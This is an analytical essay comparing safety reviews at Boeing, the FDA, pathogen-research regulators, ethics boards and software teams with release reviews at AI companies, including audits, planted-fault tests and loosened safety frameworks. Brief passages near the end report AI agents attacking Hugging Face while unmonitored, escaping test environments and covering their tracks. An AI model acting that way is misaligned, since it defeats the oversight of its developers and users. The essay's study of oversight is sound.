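Boeing says it told the FAA many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and the committee accepts that some communications included this. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some of the safety documents to describe the change. Information about MCAS had also reached separate groups at the FAA in fragments.

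The higher limit made safety depend much more on how fast a pilot reacted. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly to an unwanted activation within four seconds. MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move a little over one degree in that time. If the pilot took ten seconds, it would move the full 2.5 degrees. Under the old limit, a single activation would have stopped at 0.6 degrees after about two seconds, however slow the pilot was. MCAS could also activate again, and it did so more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight.

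The redesign is only part of the explanation. More than three years before it, the slow reaction in the simulator had given Boeing a reason to doubt the four-second assumption. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind that assumption. In June 2016, a Boeing engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The people who met a week later to discuss the problem decided that their changes needed no additional flight testing.

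The FAA's own review also had a timing problem. Boeing submitted its analysis of how MCAS could fail around when the FAA authorises official test flights, which the panel concluded was "much too late" for the agency to influence the design. Early documents had gone out of date, and the later ones arrived when changes were expensive.

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. The Boeing unit that did this work on the agency's behalf had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The panel believes that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. Nobody can be sure, but an outside engineer could well have caught the system's dependence on a single sensor. An earlier MCAS that Boeing fitted to a military tanker used at least two sensors and could move the stabiliser only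 once per activation.

After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency, but no breach of the rules. The plane had passed every required review. The process lacked a dependable way to reopen an assessment when the design changed, and the panel recommended adding "feedback paths" for this purpose. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about design changes that would materially alter what they have already submitted.

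Such a duty still depends on the company recognising that a change is material. Boeing had promised airlines a plane that pilots of the previous 737 could fly without simulator training, so it had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. The committee found it hard to tell whether Boeing's omissions were deliberate deception or poor judgement. Either way, a company that already has an approval will be tempted to see later changes as small.

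### What drug trials miss

Companies test new drugs on people in stages. In phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to a few hundred patients and gives the first good evidence of whether the drug works. In phase 3, researchers compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in several hundred to a few thousand patients. Companies move to a larger group only after the previous stage has gone well enough, so a drug with common and serious side effects usually harms few people before the company drops it.

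The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether to approve the drug, traditionally based on at least two well-controlled trials. Phase 4 studies follow approval. According to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, the FDA has put more weight on this later evidence over the past decade, while companies have increasingly used faster routes to approval that often allow fewer and shorter trials.

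The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of producing even one case. If two million people then took the drug, about 200 would have the reaction. Harms that resemble ordinary illness are even harder to detect, because one heart attack in a trial is weak evidence about the drug.

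Some harms also take longer to appear than the trial lasts. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on the market, because a long trial had found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. The difference became clear only after about 18 months of use.

In a 2017 study in *JAMA*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues measured how often the FDA finds new risks after approval. They followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living sources) that the agency approved from 2001 to 2010. The FDA later took safety action on 71 of them, or 32%. In half of these cases, the first action came more than 4.2 years after approval. *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, by katheride, reproduces the study's summary.

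That percentage is not an error rate. Of the 123 actions the researchers counted, 61 were new boxed warnings, the FDA's most prominent kind, 59 were safety announcements, and only three were withdrawals. Doctors can often keep prescribing a drug after a new warning, with more care about who gets it. Approving a drug with some unknown rare risk may also be the right decision if patients badly need it. The percentage could also understate the harm, because the FDA can act only on problems that somebody has found.

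In a more recent study covering a longer period, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues followed 560 products approved from 2001 to 2019 and found later safety actions for 130 of them, or 23%. They wanted to know whether a 2007 law that gave the FDA more power to monitor drugs after approval had made a difference. Within five years of approval, the agency had acted on 20.7% of the products approved before the law took effect and 14.4% of those approved afterwards. The difference could be due to chance.

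Among products with an action in those five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The drop is consistent with better monitoring, but it is weak evidence that the law worked, since the study found no significant overall difference in the time to a first action. The FDA seemed to know which drugs to worry about. When it had required further studies under the law as a condition of approval, the first safety action tended to come about three times sooner. Some of those studies may have found the problems themselves, which would be a good result where reviewers pass their doubts on to a later review.

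Rates of later safety action for particular groups of drugs depend heavily on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports such actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) that the FDA approved by a faster route between 2011 and 2020. That figure includes ordinary new warnings on a drug's label. Counting only boxed warnings, safety announcements and withdrawals, as Downing and colleagues did, leaves at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%). Downing and colleagues still found more than twice as many actions for products with accelerated approval as for comparable products without it, which is some reason to think that less evidence before approval means more safety problems discovered afterward.

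### Do deadlines make drug reviews worse?

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and the agency has promised to meet deadlines in return. In 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or within six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

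In a 2008 study of the effect of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had a 14% chance of a severe safety problem later, meaning a withdrawal or a boxed warning, compared with 3% for other drugs. The FDA objected that their data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but replied that the agency's records were also missing many. He then published corrected figures and his raw data, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*.

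The corrected rates were 15% for 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for 226 others. The correction reduced the ratio between the two groups from nearly five to three, which weakened the finding but did not remove it. These percentages correspond to only about 13 and 11 drugs, and a rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 18 percentage points for the difference.

Downing and colleagues later found a similar pattern: products approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many safety actions as other products (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). The two studies aren't fully independent, because both include drugs approved from 2001 to 2005, but Downing and colleagues used a longer follow-up and a broader measure of safety problems.

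The difficulty of the cases may also explain the pattern, apart from deadline pressure. A drug that raises difficult questions takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be undecided as the deadline approaches. The same difficulty could lead to safety problems later, even if the reviewers did nothing differently. Other results fit this explanation, since fast reviews often involve easy cases. In the Downing study, products that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many later actions, and Doernberg and colleagues found that problems tended to surface sooner for products with reviews of more than 400 days.

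Both explanations are probably partly right. A deadline does no harm when the review is easy, but a reviewer who still has doubts can settle the matter on time by approving the drug, whereas asking for another study would delay the decision. A company or regulator could reduce the danger by committing in advance to extend the deadline whenever a question is unresolved. It could also check whether its past approvals cluster just before the due date.

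### Experiments with results that nobody expected

In the late 1990s, a team in Canberra led by Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw was trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice, which cause plagues on Australian farms. The researchers used a modified mousepox virus as the carrier and added a mouse gene that they hoped would strengthen the immune response. The virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even many that had been vaccinated against it. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, so the result suggested a way to make smallpox harder to vaccinate against. The team discussed at length whether to publish the result, and did so in 2001.

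A reviewer with only the original plan would have seen a pest-control project using a virus that is harmless to people. The immunologists Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs argued in a letter to the *Journal of Virology* that the danger was more predictable, because earlier work on the gene and on related viruses had pointed to it. They may have been right about the deaths of the resistant mice, but a review board would have needed someone who knew that research and thought to apply it to a mouse contraceptive. A rule requiring the team to stop and consult someone when the mice began dying would not have depended on anyone predicting the deaths.

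In the 2011 dispute over H5N1 bird flu, by contrast, the researchers were looking for the dangerous property. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin wanted to learn whether the virus could become capable of spreading through the air between mammals. Both teams produced viruses that spread this way between ferrets, which catch flu in much the way people do. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund the work, but the most serious public review began only after the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

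In December 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals leave out key details. The researchers paused their experiments the next month. By then the viruses existed, many scientists had handled the manuscripts, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

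The board could still have limited how widely the method spread, but it was too late to ask for a safer laboratory or a different experiment. The purpose of the experiments was clear from the start, so reviewers could have raised both options before the work began, with a fair idea of the danger.

### US rules on dangerous pathogens since 2012

The US government first responded by reviewing such projects earlier. In March 2012, it told agencies to check whether research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins might produce any of seven worrying effects. In October 2014, it stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It lifted this pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review before funding.

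That review covered research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen. This wording fits projects like the H5N1 experiments but misses ones like the mousepox project. It also leaves the first decision to people who may not foresee the danger. In the review's first years, the department sent only a handful of projects through the full process.

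A broader policy followed in May 2024, with a year for institutions to prepare. Researchers were to assess their work when they proposed it and keep assessing it as results came in, so scientists who unexpectedly got a dangerous result would have had to report it. The policy combined a gate at the proposal stage with a simple form of continuous review.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, at least until the government had revised or replaced the 2024 policy. The order allowed 120 days for this, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. Scientists began 2026 with the suspension still in place and no settled rules to replace it.

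A suspension stops some dangerous experiments from starting. But a scientist still has to judge whether a planned experiment counts as dangerous, and work that nobody thought to suspend can produce an unexpected result. The 2014 pause and the 2025 order also applied only to federal money, so they did not cover privately funded laboratories.

### Stanford's review before funding

Universities have ethics boards for research on people, but under US federal rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A project that needs no human volunteers may not go to a board at all, so much AI research gets no ethics review, even if the technology could harm many people later.

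Stanford University tried to fill this gap with its Ethics and Society Review, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues described in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021. Researchers who won a grant from the university's institute for human-centred AI had to write a statement about the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of professors from several fields commented on the statement and could ask for changes. The researchers received no money until they had completed this process.

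The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It most often raised harms to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, possible misuse, and data that represented some groups poorly. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%), and all were willing to go through it again. The interval is wide because few people answered.

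This is encouraging for a review of plans, though the researchers were judging their own projects and the study had no comparison group. They may all have been willing to return because the review was useful, or because it was undemanding. The study also ended too soon to show whether the changes prevented any harm.

Because funding depended on the review, the panel could influence projects while their plans were still easy to change. It mostly raised concerns that a thoughtful reader could find in a proposal, such as whose data a project would use. It had no comparable way to learn what the researchers discovered a year later, unless they told it. A university could improve on this by paying the grant in parts and asking about unexpected results before each payment.

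### Which of these problems does AI development share?

AI companies share Boeing's problem with late changes, and theirs is probably worse. Boeing made one major change to MCAS during a certification that took almost five years. An AI company may retrain a model several times in the weeks before release, then connect it to new tools afterwards. Meta presumes that a model with a minor addition keeps its previous rating. This carries the same risk as Boeing's description of MCAS, because each addition can look minor to the people who make it.

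An approval would be less likely to go out of date unnoticed if it stated its limits. Reviewers could approve a particular checkpoint for use with certain tools, permissions and task lengths, and any increase beyond those limits would reopen the review. In Boeing's case, an approval for "no more than 0.6 degrees" would have expired in March 2016 without anybody having to decide whether the change was important. But the limits would have to cover the right things, and an ability gained in retraining may not show up in a list of tools.

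AI developers also face medicine's problem with rare harms. They can repeat a test a hundred thousand times at little cost, while every extra patient in a drug trial takes money and time. But drug companies test on real patients with the disease. AI companies often test on imitations of real work, and Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview shows how much these can leave out. The nearest equivalent to a phase 3 trial is a limited release to real users, with a comparison group and someone checking for harm as well as customer satisfaction.

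AI companies have much less time than the FDA to find out what their reviews missed. Half of the first safety actions in the Downing study came more than four years after approval, and most AI companies would have replaced a model several times by then. If a model had a slow effect on its users, such as growing emotional dependence, the company might withdraw it for commercial reasons before anyone had measured the effect, and its successor might have the same effect. To detect it, researchers would have to follow the users from one model to the next.

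Launch dates can pressure AI reviewers in the same way that review deadlines pressure the FDA, but a company can usually move its own launch date. OpenAI, for example, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its developer conference.

Training a frontier model resembles the mousepox experiment in that the people doing it can't fully predict the result. It is riskier in one respect, because a model with tools may act while its developers are still discussing what to do, whereas the modified virus stayed in its laboratory during those discussions. A rule about whom to tell and what to stop is therefore useful only if the model is also contained. Publishing the H5N1 papers was more like releasing a model's weights, since nobody could have recalled the details once the journals had printed them.

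## When does a safety review become a rubber stamp?

A review can come at the right moment and still make no difference. Counting approvals is the obvious way to look for such reviews. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority examined about a million technology changes at financial firms. sysdesign-wiki quotes its finding that the firms' internal approval boards passed more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards rejected no changes in 2019. The site concludes that a board with a 100% approval rate cannot be filtering out risk.

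A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that a review board is a rubber stamp, because teams may fix or drop dangerous proposals before a strict board sees them. In a hypothetical example, two boards each review 100 proposals and reject two, both dangerous. The first board received three dangerous proposals and approved one of them, while the second received 20 and approved 18. Both boards approved 98% of proposals, so an outsider who doesn't know how many were dangerous can't tell the boards apart.

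Other signs are more informative, though a company could fake some of them.

| Sign of a real review | What an outsider could ask to see | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Plans change | The plan before and after the review, with the reviewers' comments | Reviewers may ask for trivial edits |
| Reviewers have enough time | The days between receiving the final model and the decision, and any tests they dropped | Automation can make a short review thorough |
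| Leaders give reasons when they overrule a finding | Signed reasons, written before anyone knows the outcome | Reviewers may have stopped raising objections |
| Somebody can stop the work | Who that is, and when they last did it | The power may cover release but not training |
| Reviewers find planted faults | The share they found and how long it took | Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones |

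Planted faults are the most direct of these tests, because whoever plants them knows the right answer. In the example, the first board catches two-thirds of dangerous proposals and the second catches a tenth. If an auditor added five dangerous proposals to each board's pile, the first board would miss all five about 0.4% of the time and the second about 59%.

### A fictitious study sent to real ethics boards

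The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a test like this on the boards that approve medical research on people. According to BioWorld, Bart Stupak, the congressman whose subcommittee requested the test, said he wanted to know whether the boards were "rubber stamping research studies" and whether researchers shopped around for quick, cheap approval.

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes a test of three commercial ethics boards. GAO investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They made the device's study resemble examples of "significant risk" in official guidance, then sent it to the boards.

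One board approved the study unanimously. Its minutes described the study as "probably very safe", and the only change it required was a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level. The investigators had falsely told the board that the FDA had cleared the device. The board accepted this as a reason to skip further risk assessment, although a quick search of the FDA's public database would have shown no clearance. It also never asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the study plan.

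The other two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one board called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board." But neither board questioned the forged licence or the researcher's invented career.

The test covered only three boards, chosen partly because they required less paperwork, so it can't show how common such approvals were. Even in a random sample, one approval out of three would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The test does show that good timing isn't enough, because all three boards saw the plan before any patient could be hurt and had full authority to refuse it, and one still approved it.

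The board that approved the study had reportedly rejected only one of 356 proposals in five years, and it advertised the speed of its reviews. Companies could choose which board to use, so a board that asked hard questions risked losing business. The GAO also set up a fake ethics board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked this board to approve a new clinic for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others inquired about its services.

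Reviewers of AI models also receive claims that they could check but may take on trust. For example, a team may tell them that an earlier version of the model passed the full set of tests. Reviewers should then find out how much the model has changed since, as the FAA needed to do with MCAS.

### Nimrod and the safety case that everyone expected to succeed

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had finished writing a safety case for the aircraft type the year before, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

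*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the main dangers. It found that BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", but had given the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ did not insist that BAE Systems finish it.

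The people working on the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became what Haddon-Cave called a "tick-box" exercise. Evidence against that assumption was available, since the fleet had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

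Having more evidence doesn't always make a later review better. The Nimrod team had three decades of evidence but had already decided the aircraft was safe. AI companies can likewise prejudge a model that resembles its predecessor. OpenAI left the models that attacked Hugging Face unmonitored because it had underestimated them.

Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be renamed "risk cases", kept short, and written by people who understand the system. OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before frontier training could easily lead to a long document instead, written by a specialist team that already expects the run to go ahead. A company could reduce that danger by paying a second group to write the best argument that the model is unsafe and requiring executives to answer it.

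### Outside approval of software changes

Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, who founded the research programme DORA, surveyed people who build and run software from 2014 to 2017. Their questions included whether somebody outside the team had to approve changes. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes their conclusion that organisations requiring outside approval were slower to deliver changes, released less often and took longer to recover from failures, but their changes failed about as often as everyone else's.

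One explanation, from DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change as part of normal development, with continuous testing and monitoring to catch problems quickly.

These are correlations between survey answers, and an organisation with fragile software may have introduced a board because its changes kept failing. In that case the board might be helping even though the failure rate looks ordinary. The "outside" approver was often a manager with little knowledge of the code, so the finding is weak evidence about expert testers such as METR. Most software failures can also be reversed, unlike the theft of model weights.

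DORA's advice therefore suits frequent small updates better than a company's first use of a much more capable model. If every small update needed a full committee review, developers would have a reason to combine updates, and the problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o update came from combined changes.

### When do companies bring in safety staff?

Two interview studies describe responsible AI work before the first frontier safety frameworks. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues published theirs in 2021, based on semi-structured interviews with 26 people who did this work at 19 organisations. Most described organisations that acted mainly in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Some did the work on top of their official jobs, and their employers didn't count it when judging their performance.

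In 2023, Sanna Ali and colleagues reported on interviews with about two dozen technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. They often had no authority to require changes, so they relied on persuasion, and product managers could see them as a threat to the schedule. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they needed, and people who raised problems took a personal risk.

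We can't tell from either study how often this happens, and people who are frustrated with their employer may be more willing to talk. The interviewees also dealt largely with issues such as fairness, for which companies had few agreed tests. Staff who test for hacking ability today can cite numerical results and a published framework, but a launch date can put the same pressure on them.

OpenAI's reorganisation in the summer of 2026 suggests that the other problem persists too. The company merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, published by aidatumpoint, quotes a memo in which Chen wrote that "release cycles have come down greatly" while demands on safety were increasing. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was due to leave at the end of July. The Next Web lists three safety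 teams that OpenAI had disbanded since 2024.

The argument for the merger was that it would give safety staff a "more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. That could well bring them in earlier, when plans are easier to change. But they now work under the executive responsible for building the models, which may make it harder for them to recommend stopping. Letting them take serious objections directly to the board would preserve some independence without moving them away from the research.

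### Less time to test

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to test a new model, compared with months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. That is better than giving them only an early version, but it doesn't show whether they had enough time with the final one.

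Testers made similar complaints in July 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some had days instead of weeks for testing. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed both problems to the companies' control over access: "you have to stay on their good side." Testers who depend on a company for access also have a reason to soften a critical report.

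Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a client wanted a benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Buying one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. Testers with plenty of time can therefore still run a weak test because they can't afford a harder one.

A short review isn't necessarily a rubber stamp, because automated tests that once took a month may now take a day, and a company can start its slow tests on an earlier checkpoint. It's better to judge a review by what the testers had to leave out than by how many days it took. If results were still improving when time ran out, as happened in some outside tests of Mythos Preview, the decision-makers should know that before they approve the model.

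David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, criticised the company's speed when he resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years there. Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026) reports that he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of the *Preparedness Framework*.

Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but now "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He blamed recent errors partly on how quickly and flexibly people worked. He wanted AI companies to plan slowly and build layers of backup, as nuclear plants do, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. A week later he told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead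 David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson was in an unusually good position to judge, and he described his former colleagues as smart people who tried to make good choices. But his complaint was mainly about speed and care, not about leaders overruling reviewers who had found a danger. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier because of its safety tests, so at least one of its reviews could still stop a launch. A company can have an effective release review and still be careless during earlier research.

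### Rules that changed when they began to bind

A company can also keep its reviews but loosen the rules about how it must respond to their findings. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. By February 2026, such a pause looked much more likely, and Anthropic made its firm promises to delay depend on where its competitors stood.

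Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. It also considered some of the strongest safeguards too difficult for one company to achieve alone. It had found that it often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that without clear thresholds, danger might rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

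Anthropic's reasons are serious, but competition was already well known in 2023. The company had hoped that other developers and governments would adopt similar rules, and by 2026 it could see that they had not gone far enough. This explains the change but doesn't make it harmless. Uncertain test results are also a poor reason to relax a rule about dangerous models, since a firm rule is most useful when nobody can be sure whether a model is dangerous.

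OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework*, 11 days after concluding that Astra might have reached the Critical level. It wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework and covers training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI described the new measures as part of a broader tightening, and that most of the old framework dated from 2023.

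An article in The Next Web was more sceptical. In July, OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team responsible for the framework, describing the move as streamlining before a possible stock market listing. The article argued that until the new framework appeared, the only number outsiders could hold OpenAI to was its 20% estimate for the computing power needed for monitoring.

One way to judge such a revision is to apply the old and new rules to the same case. If Anthropic had a model that its safeguards couldn't contain and a competitor close behind, it would have to pause under the 2023 promise but could continue under the 2026 policy, so the rule became weaker. OpenAI's case is mixed because it added monitoring that its old framework did not require, but continued some Astra training, which the old rule may not have allowed.

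Companies need to revise their rules, because nobody in 2023 could have anticipated the models of 2026. But a company deciding whether to stop its own model has an obvious conflict of interest. It could apply the old rule to the case that prompted the revision and the new one from the next model onwards. If the old rule would be clearly harmful in that case, the company could publish its reasons for departing from it.

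### Which remedies work at which stage?

Embedded assessors, like those now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic, can in principle help at any stage. They can read a training plan, watch how staff use an internal model and see whether the company is loosening its safety standards to meet a launch date. They are most useful before release, when other outsiders have little to examine. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, wants outside testing to happen during training. Assessors already inside the company could start much sooner than a team that has to negotiate access for each model.

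Embedded assessors lack authority. One who saw OpenAI's security alert on 27 June might have recognised the danger but had no power to stop the test. The right to take an objection straight to the board, and to publish it if the board does nothing, would give the assessor some leverage. The company also shouldn't be able to end the arrangement as soon as a report is unwelcome.

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check a company's controls and report directly to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of audit.

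| What the auditors examine | How quickly the result goes out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities and safeguards | Quickly | High | High |
| Surrounding systems, such as monitoring and access controls | More slowly | Medium | Medium |
| Decisions, such as who can stop a release | Slowest | Low | Low |

According to Gomez and colleagues, auditing a model before release may be impractical because developers change their models so often. Audits of systems suit training and internal use much better. An auditor could check whether the monitors cover every job in which a model uses tools. This check would have exposed the gap at OpenAI without anyone having to predict what the agents would do.

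Audits of decisions are cheap and last longest, so companies will probably prefer them, but they are also the easiest to reduce to paperwork. Haddon-Cave listed audits that look only at process among the common faults of safety cases. An auditor who confirms that a company has an escalation procedure should also pick a few real alerts and trace what happened to each one.

Mandatory audits have the advantage that a company can't decline them. Illinois will require yearly audits, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so the audits are too infrequent to review each one before release. An auditor could still check afterwards how the company had handled training and internal use.

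The GAO investigation is also a warning about legal requirements that nobody enforces. To get federal money for research on people, organisations had to file an assurance with the US health department, promising to follow the ethical rules. The investigators obtained one for their invented company, naming their own fake ethics board as its reviewer. The department received about 600 registrations and applications a month and had three employees to review them, or about ten per person each working day. Officials admitted the process was not meaningful protection. Yet one of the boards that rejected the fake study said the assurance number had made the company look credible.

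An AI audit could give false comfort if the auditor only collects documents, or if the developer can choose the auditor who asks the fewest questions. A regulator could assign the auditors instead, and occasionally test them by planting faults for them to find.

Outsiders can also investigate after a serious incident. The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* describes METR's proposal that independent researchers lead or closely review these investigations. The researchers would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for the origin of the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so its findings would come too late for the model that caused the incident unless the company keeps that model out of use in the meantime.

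In May 2026, METR published a review of internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which also shared non-public information with it. The review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. A company that thinks an incident was a one-off can compare it with these.

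Planted faults can help test reviews at every stage, but most such tests end when a reviewer notices the fault. They should continue until someone makes a decision. A company could plant a flaw in a training plan, or trigger a realistic alert during a test at three in the morning, without telling the people on duty. It would then record whether they noticed, whom they called and how long the work continued.
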